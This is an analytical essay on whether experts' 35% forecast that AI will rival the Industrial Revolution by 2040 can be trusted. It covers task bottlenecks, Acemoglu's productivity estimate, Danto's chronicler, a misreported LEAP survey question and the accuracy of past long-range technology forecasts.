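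In a simple economic model of this argument, output depends on two equally important groups of tasks. AI can do the first group, such as drafting and calculation, but people have to do the second, such as laboratory work and negotiation. How much AI helps depends on how well more of one group can make up for less of the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. If it is below 1, even an unlimited amount of one group produces only limited output.

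Let the elasticity be 0.5, which means the groups substitute poorly for each other. If a and b are the amounts of work done in the two groups, then

output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

At the start, a, b and output all equal 1. If AI makes the first group ten times as productive, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If AI makes it a thousand times as productive, output rises to just under 2. Even infinite productivity in the first group would only double output, because the 0.5 for the second group stays the same.

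If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the 0.5 for the human tasks becomes 0.1, so output can rise at most tenfold. Average incomes in rich countries took about two centuries to rise more than tenfold after the Industrial Revolution began, so a tenfold gain by 2040 would be immense. The model can therefore support Level 9 as well as Level 8, depending on how many tasks remain for people.

| Share of tasks AI can do without limit | Highest possible output, if the other tasks get no extra workers | Highest possible output, if all the displaced workers move to the other tasks |
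|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last column shows how much the tenfold limit depends on assuming that the people who used to do the other 90% of the work don't help with the final 10%. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, ten times as many people would be doing those tasks, and the limit would rise to a hundredfold. Real economies would fall somewhere between the two columns, because extra people can't relieve every bottleneck. Adding doctors won't shorten a five-year drug trial to a week, for example, and adding lawyers might prolong a planning dispute.

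Either way, the limit rises very steeply near full automation. Automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first few, so the dispute is about which tasks will remain. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the answer depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a human can, and sees no reason to expect any task to stay permanently out of reach. If AI can't do something, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

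That seems a plausible way to automate many tasks, but it works less well when the obstacle is permission, trust or legal responsibility. A model can learn from recordings of judges, but a society still has to decide whether to let it pass sentence. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) go further and call some attempts to automate all human labor "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds. They would rather researchers build AI that makes teams of people more capable.

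Narayanan and Kapoor add two reasons why automating a large share of tasks may achieve less than expected. Earlier computers have already sped up much of the work that AI does well, so speeding it up further often won't remove what holds an organization back. In law and scientific research, competition may also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many arguments, the judge has more to read and neither side gains much.

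The panel's forecasts suggest that many bottlenecks could remain in 2040. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039.

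This figure is rough because it combines medians, and it predates AI's mathematical breakthroughs in the autumn. Still, it is well below the 35% experts gave to Level 9 or above. Either many of them think AI can match the Industrial Revolution without being able to do nearly all office work, or their answers to the two questions aren't very consistent. Someone who believes the AGI forecast and takes bottlenecks seriously should probably put less than 35% on Level 9 or above.

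### Acemoglu's calculation

People who expect Level 7 or lower can cite a much smaller estimate of AI's economic effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize later that year, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States over the following ten years. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital.

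His method is to multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cut costs by 10% on a tenth of the economy's tasks, for example, productivity would rise by about 1%. He filled in the numbers as follows:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks, according to an earlier study of what language models can help with.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of these within ten years. He took this number from a study of computer vision. Multiplying 19.9% by 23% leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
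3. AI would reduce labor costs on these tasks by 27%. This is the average from two experiments, one on business writing and one on customer support.
4. Labor accounts for a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%.
5. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%.

That gain is for the whole decade, and the American economy normally achieves roughly as much in a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because both experiments involved tasks that AI can learn easily, since it is fairly clear what a good answer looks like. He lowered the estimate to less than 0.53% to allow for harder tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure.

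The calculation's inputs are now out of date. The customer-support experiment studied an assistant from 2020 and 2021 based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the writing experiment used a version of ChatGPT from before GPT-4. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. The best result had been an hour and a half when the Wave 8 survey opened less than three weeks earlier. AI can now help with more tasks than people judged possible in 2023, and it saves more labor on some of them. The 23% figure is harder to update, because better AI makes more tasks worth automating but companies may still be slow to automate them.

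The rows below show how much the answer depends on these numbers. The first is Acemoglu's estimate, and the others use his method with more generous assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Saving in total cost | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Companies use AI for every task it could affect | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI halves labor costs on half of all tasks | 50% | about 27% | about 13% |

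A gain of 13% in a decade would be about twenty times Acemoglu's estimate and would more than double the usual pace of productivity growth, but it would still fall far short of a second Industrial Revolution. Cost savings alone, even large ones, are unlikely to get AI to Level 9. AI would probably also have to produce new goods and discoveries, as in the feedback model. Acemoglu left the transformation of scientific research out of his calculation because he considered it unlikely within ten years. That was reasonable in 2024, but AI's results in mathematics have weakened this part of his argument more than any other.

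His estimate is also weaker evidence about AI's place on Silver's scale than it may seem, because the LEAP question is about AI's impact on society, and productivity is only one kind of impact. In his slides, Narayanan describes the internet's effects on productivity as small, even though most office work now depends on it, yet Silver puts the internet at Level 8. Social media is a high 7 for reasons that have little to do with output per worker.

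AI could easily have large effects of this kind. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expects 30% of American adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2040, up from 6% in 2025. In Wave 8, 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. If these experts are right, AI will have changed ordinary life a great deal, regardless of its effect on productivity.

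### The reasons for low forecasts

In the summer of 2025, the LEAP panelists who gave AI a low rank mainly cited bottlenecks in energy, computer chips and factory capacity, which better software can't easily supply. Some added that reaching the highest ranks would require new political and economic arrangements as well as new technology. Others pointed out that earlier inventions, such as computers and the internet, took decades to change people's lives.

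Another common reason was that growth doesn't last. One panelist argued that AI could reach the upper levels only through sustained exponential growth, whereas growth in nature, such as that of bacteria, follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is scathing about most arguments that AI won't become very powerful, but this was one of the few that gave him pause in 2024. However, nobody knows when growth will level off, and AI could still reach Level 9 if it had automated most research by then.

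Other panelists doubted that AI was very new or very useful. One described it as a kind of "super-Google search" that still depended on the data people gave it. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since refuted that description, though it was defensible for many chatbots in 2025. Another panelist asked how AI would deliver what people want, such as better and cheaper healthcare, and expected the average citizen to get little beyond improved games and cheaper goods. This is still a good question, because a new drug helps patients only if somebody agrees to pay for it.

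### Which low levels are still possible

Levels 5 and 6 are no longer plausible ratings for AI. A Level 6 technology disrupts its own field and has some effects beyond it, as the video recorder disrupted home entertainment and affected the film industry. By the end of 2026, hundreds of millions of people were using AI for writing, programming, study and advice, and it was changing how schools teach and how software companies work. Many LEAP panelists already thought in 2025 that AI had passed Level 6. The 16% probability that experts gave to Level 6 or below that summer looked high even then.

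A panelist could put AI there only by expecting people to largely stop using it, or by reading "net impact" as benefits minus harms and expecting the two to cancel out. That reading doesn't fit the scale very well, since Silver gives nuclear weapons a 9.

Level 7 is still possible. Silver describes a 7 as having a measurable impact on people's everyday lives. AI already has that, so it would rank as a 7 if its impact didn't grow much more by 2040. This could happen if its abilities stopped improving soon, or if companies used it widely but bottlenecks and competition absorbed most of the gains. In 2025 the experts put a 28% chance on slow progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI remains a capable assistant and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that scenario much less likely.

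Even if AI stopped improving, companies and governments would have fourteen years to make better use of the AI they already have. Mowshowitz calls this disappointing scenario, in which people spend years getting the most out of existing AI, "only internet big." That would still be Level 8 on Silver's scale. For AI to end up at Level 7, both its progress and its use would have to disappoint.

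## The case that no probability on this question can be trusted

People who expect Level 9 and people who expect Level 8 both assume that the question can be forecast. A more radical criticism is that the experts' 35% isn't worth arguing about, because the question may be too vague to have an answer, it may be far too early to judge AI's place in history, and a slightly different wording might have produced a very different number.

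### One future, several levels

The most obvious problem is the word "net". A panelist could take it to mean AI's benefits minus its harms, or the overall size of the change, with good and bad effects both adding to it. Silver's high rank for nuclear weapons shows that he means size, but the Institute left them out of the examples it gave the panel, so panelists who hadn't read his book had less evidence of what he meant. The scale also has no negative levels, so a panelist who subtracts harms has nowhere to put a catastrophe.

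The examples are also a problem. The Institute added the Industrial Revolution to Silver's examples of Level 9, but that was a century or so of inventions, together with the factories, railways and cities that grew up around them. Matching all of that is much harder than matching Silver's printing press. Yet when Murphy and colleagues summarize the results, they illustrate Level 9 with the printing press, which wasn't on the panel's list.

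Each level also has a label, a description and some examples, and these can conflict. Electricity is an example of Level 8, but it surely fits the description of Level 9, "altering the course of human history." AI could easily be the technology of the century, which is the label for Level 8, and still matter much less than electricity did, if the century's other technologies matter little. The question also doesn't specify what period of a past technology's history to compare with AI. Agriculture has had about ten thousand years to change society. Most panelists probably compared AI in 2040 with everything agriculture has done in that time, but someone could reasonably compare it with the little that farming had achieved after its first few decades.

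Suppose two panelists expect the same 2040. AI does half of all office work and has helped to cure several common diseases, but it has also ended many careers and given governments a cheap way to watch everyone. One panelist counts all of this as impact, decides that history has changed course, and chooses Level 9. The other subtracts the harms, compares what is left with the Industrial Revolution, and chooses Level 7. Their ratings are nominally a hundredfold apart, even though they predict the same events.

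Differences like this alone could produce the headline figure. If half the panel read Level 9 generously and gave 50% to Level 9 or above, while the other half read it strictly and gave 20%, the average would be 35%, even if everyone had the same expectations about AI.

Still, the vagueness has limits. No sensible reading puts a second Industrial Revolution at Level 6, or a slightly better search engine at Level 9. The Institute also watches for questions that panelists misunderstand. In Wave 3 it dropped the answers to a question about how much class time American schoolchildren would spend with AI tutors, because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. It kept the 2040 question, so presumably the panelists' written reasons showed no split that bad, though people don't always write down how they interpret a word like "net." The close match between experts and superforecasters in the spring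 of 2026 is weaker evidence of a shared reading than it looks, because if both groups contain the same mix of generous and strict readers, their averages will match however vague the question is.

Even with better wording, some disagreements that have little to do with AI would remain. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that experts differ over whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different views of history, including how far ahead it makes sense to look and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but he thinks each one builds on the last and rises more steeply, so progress as a whole never slows. He and the LEAP panelist who expected AI's growth to level off could agree on every technical fact about today's AI and still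 disagree widely about 2040.

Such arguments are older than computers. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to technology in general and then to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini conclude that debates about AI's future need a wider range of expertise. This is a fair reason to add people to LEAP's panel, which had no separate group of historians, but it doesn't justify ignoring the people already on it.

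### Danto's chronicler

In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even perfect knowledge of the present would not reveal its historical importance. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down at once. In 1618 the Chronicler could record that rebels in Prague had thrown royal officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could know how long the fighting would last. Likewise, the Chronicler could not record at Isaac Newton's birth that a great scientist had been born.

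Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes one event by referring to a later one. Historians need such sentences because calling an event important is usually a claim about what it led to. More research in 1618 would not have solved the Chronicler's problem, because the later events had not yet happened.

Danto's argument is most damaging to LEAP Levels 9 and 10, which make up the 35%. On the last day of 2040, an Ideal Chronicler could check whether AI was affecting people's daily lives, as Level 7 requires, or disrupting society broadly, as Level 8 requires. But whether AI had altered the course of human history would depend partly on what happened afterwards.

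The philosophy paper *What did Danto show?* points out that people can also miss an event's significance because they lack the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils. Neither noticed that the scratched rocks and heaps of debris around them were plain evidence that a glacier had carved the valley. Darwin recognized the signs only years later. Future historians may judge AI by an idea that nobody has had yet.

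The same paper nevertheless concludes that Danto's argument has negligible practical importance, since everyone already knows that some things aren't settled yet and nobody abandons research because later ideas might improve on it. The problem also arises outside history. When a population of animals splits in two, a biologist can't tell whether a new species has begun until many generations later.

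Danto showed that the Chronicler could not *know* in 1618 that the war would last thirty years, but that doesn't rule out giving a long war a 20% chance. People use probabilities because they don't know what will happen, so the useful question is how much the present reveals about later importance.

### A test with two million diplomatic cables

Risi and four colleagues tried to measure this in *Predicting History* (2019), using 1,952,029 cables (official messages) that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, for the government's published history of American foreign policy.

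The researchers used each cable's markings to estimate how important it seemed at the time. A cable gained points if, for example, its author had classified it as secret or marked it for the president's attention, and lost points for signs of routine business. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. But across the whole collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to appear in the published history.

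The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the important cables without picking many unimportant ones. When they mixed the important cables with an equal number of others, the markings scored 0.86, compared with 0.67 for calling every cable important. With fifty unimportant cables for each important one, the markings' score fell to 0.33, and on the full collection it fell to 0.05.

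The researchers then built a rough version of Danto's Chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model on the text and markings of cables from 1973 to 1978, along with records of which ones the historians had chosen. When they tested it on cables from 1979, it scored 0.14.

| Method, on the 1979 cables | Cables picked | Correct picks | Important cables missed | Share of picks that were correct |
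|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings at the time | 770 | 17 | 151 | 2.2% |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 | 13.5% |
| Random choice | – | – | – | 0.05% |

These are poor results, and Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct." But a cable picked by its markings was about 40 times as likely to be important as one picked at random, and a cable picked by the model was about 260 times as likely. The model's score may also understate its performance, since 83 of its 173 wrong picks dealt with the same subjects as its correct ones.

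Some of the failures fit Danto's argument. Among the cables that historians chose, the model gave its second-lowest score to one about a policy against hiring gay people. It was routine administration in the 1970s, but scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

This is only indirect evidence about AI. A diplomat marks a cable as urgent because somebody has to act on it, not to help historians. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who wasn't involved, also noted in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) that the published history reflects the subjective choices of a few people. And the LEAP panel has an easier task in one respect, because everybody has already noticed AI, so the panel doesn't have to find it among a thousand obscure technologies.

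But being noticed does not guarantee lasting importance. The historians left out 753 cables from 1979 that had been picked out by the markings. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the research team, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" in how readily people call things historic. Panelists who work on AI every day could easily have the same weakness.

The study also shows that forecasters can give a reasonable probability to an event that is very hard to predict, a distinction critics of forecasting tend to miss. The model usually failed to identify which cables would matter, but its probabilities were closer to the real frequencies than those based on markings alone. But it had about 1,550 important cables to learn from, while the LEAP panelists have at most about ten Level 9 technologies. Danto's argument doesn't rule out a good probability for AI, but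 with so few examples it is hard to know how to arrive at one.

### The question that the Institute misreported

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. For example, LEAP's Wave 1 question about slow, moderate and rapid progress asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute's report originally, and wrongly, presented as a 23% chance that it would happen.

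In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 80% or 90%, not 55%.

The blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid," and that if it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. The expert's probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

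0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36

Under these assumptions, an expert who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance would answer 36% without making an error. An expert who answered 23% would believe the chance was only about 4%.

The actual question was even harder to interpret because it asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert's best answer is 36% if the scoring rule squares each error, as LEAP's does, but 20% if it uses the absolute error.

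Panelists probably didn't do any of this in the middle of a long survey. titotal suspects that many just gave their own probability of rapid progress, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. Nobody knows how many did, so nobody can convert the 23% back into a belief about AI. That makes it risky to compare the figure directly with the experts' 32% for Level 9 or above, as if both were probabilities.

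The Institute accepted the criticism and had corrected its report by early December 2025. In the new text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. But the Institute also defended the question, because it wanted something it could score and people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, a LEAP researcher, added that asking about the panel keeps an individual's quirks out of the answer. For example, an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what everybody else will say.

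titotal's response is that one number can't do both jobs. An expert who thinks rapid progress is a coin flip and trusts the panel completely would put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 50%. So would an expert who thinks the panel will vote at random. Karger also pointed out that the error affected one question in a long report, whose five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that this was fair.

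The 2040 question does not have this fault, because the Institute asked panelists directly for the probability that AI would reach each level. It could ask this way because it had given up on scoring the answers.

Other wording effects could still matter. In a 2023 survey by the Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds of one in some number and shown examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. A LEAP researcher replied to Bouchard that the gap reflects the special difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. That is plausible, and the 35% is not a very small probability. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found a milder effect in a large survey of AI researchers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave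 at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The list of levels may also have influenced the answers. Someone with no idea what to expect might spread the probability evenly over the six levels, which would put 33% on Levels 9 and 10 combined, close to the experts' 35%. The experts clearly weren't all doing this, since they gave Level 8 far more than a sixth, but a list with more low levels might have drawn some probability away from the top. The Institute could test this by giving different lists to two randomly chosen halves of the panel. The LEAP researcher who replied to Bouchard wrote that the project was already testing the effects of framing.

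### Why state a number at all

Experts should still give an answer, because governments, companies and students choosing a career have to act on some view of how much AI will matter. A government that prepares for nothing bigger than another internet is treating Level 9 as unlikely, even if no official writes down a probability. Murphy and colleagues complain that public arguments about AI contain many bold claims but few precise forecasts. The claim that "AI could transform society" is compatible with both a 5% chance and a 95% chance, so it is almost impossible to argue with. A forecast of 35% is easier to challenge, because others can at least ask the forecaster why it isn't 10%.

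The number is still imprecise. People can read Level 9 in so many ways that the difference between 32% and 35% means very little. The number is more useful as a sign that experts consider Level 9 a serious possibility but don't expect it.

### How to make the question scorable

The Institute could score a future version by holding a panel vote in 2040. To avoid repeating its mistake, it could adapt titotal's suggestion and ask each respondent two questions now, how likely AI is to reach Level 9 or above, and how likely it is that more than half of the panel will say in 2040 that it has. The Institute already uses a majority test like this in its AGI question. The vote would settle only the second question, but any gap between a person's two answers would show how far that person expects the panel to be wrong.

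The ballot should state whether harms count towards impact and compare AI with one past technology at a time, which is easier than using a tenfold scale. Danto's argument is a reason to repeat the vote in 2050 and 2060, when people will know more about what AI led to.

Murphy and colleagues describe ways to score forecasters without waiting for a question to resolve, by comparing their answers with other participants' answers. The Institute hopes to use these methods when no outside fact can settle a question. They can encourage honest and careful answers, but they can't detect a mistake that the whole panel shares.

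Researchers can check forecasts about measurable stand-ins for AI's effect on society. LEAP asks several questions that official figures or independent studies can settle in 2040, such as what share of America's electricity AI will use, which the median expert puts at 12%. Researchers have similarly been able to score old technology forecasts because many of them named a particular invention and a date. But no single measure captures AI's effect on society, since AI could use a great deal of electricity and accomplish very little.

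It might be better to ask panelists how a measurable event would change their answer. Suppose a panelist gives a 30% chance that most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI discovered. The panelist would give Level 9 or above a 70% chance if that happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 35%. Anyone with the sales figures can check the drug forecast, even though nobody can score the 35%. LEAP's version of the drug question also has results due for 2027 and 2030. If AI-discovered drugs were still earning almost nothing in 2030, the panelist would have to lower the 30%, and the 35% would fall towards 20%.

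## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

People have long made technology forecasts decades ahead, and researchers have scored some of those whose dates have passed. The results can't settle whether the experts' 35% is right, but they show how accurate informed people have been at similar tasks.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became a prominent futurist, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each item. Grades ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted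 as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

About 45% of the forecasts were correct. Kahn and Wiener were right about "pervasive business use of computers" and cheap worldwide communications, but wrong about human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of their computing and communications forecasts were correct, compared with less than about 50% in all other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could follow a trend.

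That is mildly encouraging for forecasts about AI, which depends on computing and has strong trends of its own. But a forecaster can correctly predict that every business will use computers without predicting how much this will change society.

Kahn and Wiener also indicated how confident they were, which is rare in old forecasts, by writing that they would probably endorse 90% to 95% of the list. They might have meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance. But Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a study for Open Philanthropy, used a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to estimate their confidence. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given each of the first hundred more than 83%. Only 45%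 of those came true, so they were very overconfident.

Kahn and Wiener were too confident in the outcomes they thought most likely. If the LEAP experts are overconfident in the same way, they have put too much probability on Level 8, the level they think most likely, and some of that probability belongs on the levels above and below. Correcting this could raise their 35% as easily as lower it, so Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is not a reason to cut it in half.

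### Forecasts with a date

Kahn and Wiener gave all their forecasts the same deadline, but other forecasters named a year for each event, so researchers could also check their timing. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 forecasts in a project for the US Defense Department. Only two of the nine features it tested had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

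Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew 761 usable forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment from 16 documents, the oldest from 1964. Mullins's team could establish what had happened for 435 of them.

Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, usually within 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A 1990 forecast that something would happen in 2000 succeeded if it happened between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 41% of those about population and fewer than 20% of those about the economy.

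The success rate barely changed with distance. It was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years, and 36% for more than 20. This is compatible with the earlier finding that accuracy falls with time. Mullins left out short-range forecasts, so a decline within the first ten years wouldn't show up in her results. Her rule also allows more error for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast has to fall within a six-year window, while a thirty-year forecast has an eighteen-year window. The flat success rate therefore doesn't mean that people can predict thirty years ahead as accurately as ten.

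Mullins's results for expert opinion look worrying for LEAP. Only 16% of the forecasts based on expert judgment succeeded, compared with 48% of those that extrapolated a numerical trend. She estimates that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time, so her figures don't support her conclusion that every method beat guessing. Her statistical test could show that a method was worse than guessing, but not that it was better.

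Still, judging all experts by this result would be unfair, because almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. Some of those forecasts are baffling. One predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942. The 21% figure is also doubtful, because it depends on every predicted event happening within 59 years, and many never happen.

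The success of trend extrapolation does not help much with the 2040 question either. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend when someone has measured the same thing for years, such as the cost of computing or the length of tasks AI can complete. Nobody has comparable measurements of how much a technology has changed society, so the LEAP panelists had to rely on judgment.

Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early, but this shows little about whether they tend to expect too much too soon. Mullins could calculate a timing error only if the event had eventually happened, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. A prediction of undersea cities by 1990 would be left out, because they still don't exist.

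### Why a high score can mislead

Some forecasters have done much better. In the 1990s, several writers predicted what military technology would exist by 2020, including unmanned systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found an average accuracy of 0.76. Their 2025 paper, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast.

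Military technology may be easier to predict than AI. As Kott explained in the defense magazine War on the Rocks, a major weapons program commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. A well-informed writer in 1995 could therefore have seen much of the equipment of 2020 in development. AI products such as ChatGPT are developed much faster, so forecasters get less warning of them.

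Medical experts also scored well. In 2001 a panel estimated how likely various breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and cardiovascular disease were over the next twenty years. In 2017 new experts reviewed these predictions for *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018). They judged 15 of the 17 close to correct or at least in the right direction, which is a fairly generous standard. They also identified three breakthroughs that the first panel hadn't predicted, and a success rate doesn't count such omissions.

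Even a fair success rate doesn't measure calibration. Suppose three forecasters each make 100 predictions, 76 of which come true. The first gave every prediction a 76% chance and was perfectly calibrated, the second gave 95% and was badly overconfident, and the third gave 50% and was much too cautious. You would want to treat their next forecasts very differently, even though all three were 76% correct. If the second gives another prediction a 95% chance, the real chance is probably closer to 76%.

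The score also depends on how hard the predictions were. Anyone could get 76% by making 76 predictions as safe as "armies will still use rifles in 2020" and 24 that were almost certain to fail.

| Study | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% accurate, and about 80% in computing and communications |
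| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Short to long | Whether and when the event happened | Only method and time horizon had a significant effect |
| Mullins | 435, including 128 about technology | 10 or more | Event close enough to the predicted date | 37% of technology forecasts successful |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology for 2020 | 20 to 30 | Several measures of accuracy | Average accuracy of 0.76 |
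| Shekelle and Goldman | 17 medical predictions | 20, reviewed after 16 | Close to correct, or right in direction | 15 of 17 |

The success rates range from 37% to nearly 90%, but they aren't a fair way to rank the forecasters, because the medical panel might have scored far lower if its forecasts had been judged on exact dates.

### Muehlhauser's doubts

Muehlhauser reviewed these studies for Open Philanthropy, which makes long-range forecasts about its own grants and wanted to know how much to rely on them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he reports that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasts.

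One problem is vagueness. In 1964 the RAND forecasters predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also predicted a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The LEAP question is vague too, because the panelists don't know exactly how much change counts as Level 9.

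Few forecasters gave probabilities, so researchers can rarely check calibration. Usually nobody recorded what ordinary educated people expected or what simply extending the trend would have predicted, so it is hard to tell whether a correct forecast took skill. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who produced or paid for the most famous long-range studies never went back to check them.

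Most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes that each side picks to support its view. Systematic studies reduce this selection problem but don't remove it. Mullins's team could verify only 57% of its usable forecasts, and those that are easy to check decades later may not be typical.

These are good reasons not to treat any single success rate as the accuracy of long-range forecasting in general, but weaker reasons to ignore comparisons within a study. The same eight judges used the same scale to grade Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and about everything else. Harsh or lenient judges would have changed both scores, but probably wouldn't have produced such a large gap between them. Fye and colleagues, using different forecasts and a different method, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies.

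Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who later identified the superforecasters, did the research that comes closest to meeting Muehlhauser's standards. From the 1980s on, he asked experts on politics and economics for probabilities on precisely worded questions, some looking 25 years ahead. When he published his main results in 2005, very few of the forecasts beyond five years had come due. Muehlhauser checked the results and found that accuracy had fallen towards chance by less than he had assumed, although people sometimes cite them to show that experts do no better than chance after five years.

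In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for the longer forecasts, which looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead at things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Expertise can therefore improve very long-range forecasts, but only on some subjects.

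It is unclear whether AI's effect on society is among the subjects that experts can forecast decades ahead. Most countries don't acquire nuclear weapons in any given 25-year period, so an expert can start from "no change" and look for exceptions. That starting point doesn't work for AI, which is already changing quickly. The superforecasters' record is even less informative about 2040, since most of the questions in their tournament concerned events one to six months away.

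### Karnofsky, Luu and the science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky reads the historical record more hopefully. He argues that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common reply is that nobody can predict such things. To test that reply, he asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century (Karnofsky, 2022, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*). They were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not select for accurate forecasts.

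Arb searched about a third of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein's essays, nonfiction books and interviews, and found more than 450 predictions made at least 30 years in advance. Excluding those it judged ambiguous or near misses, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

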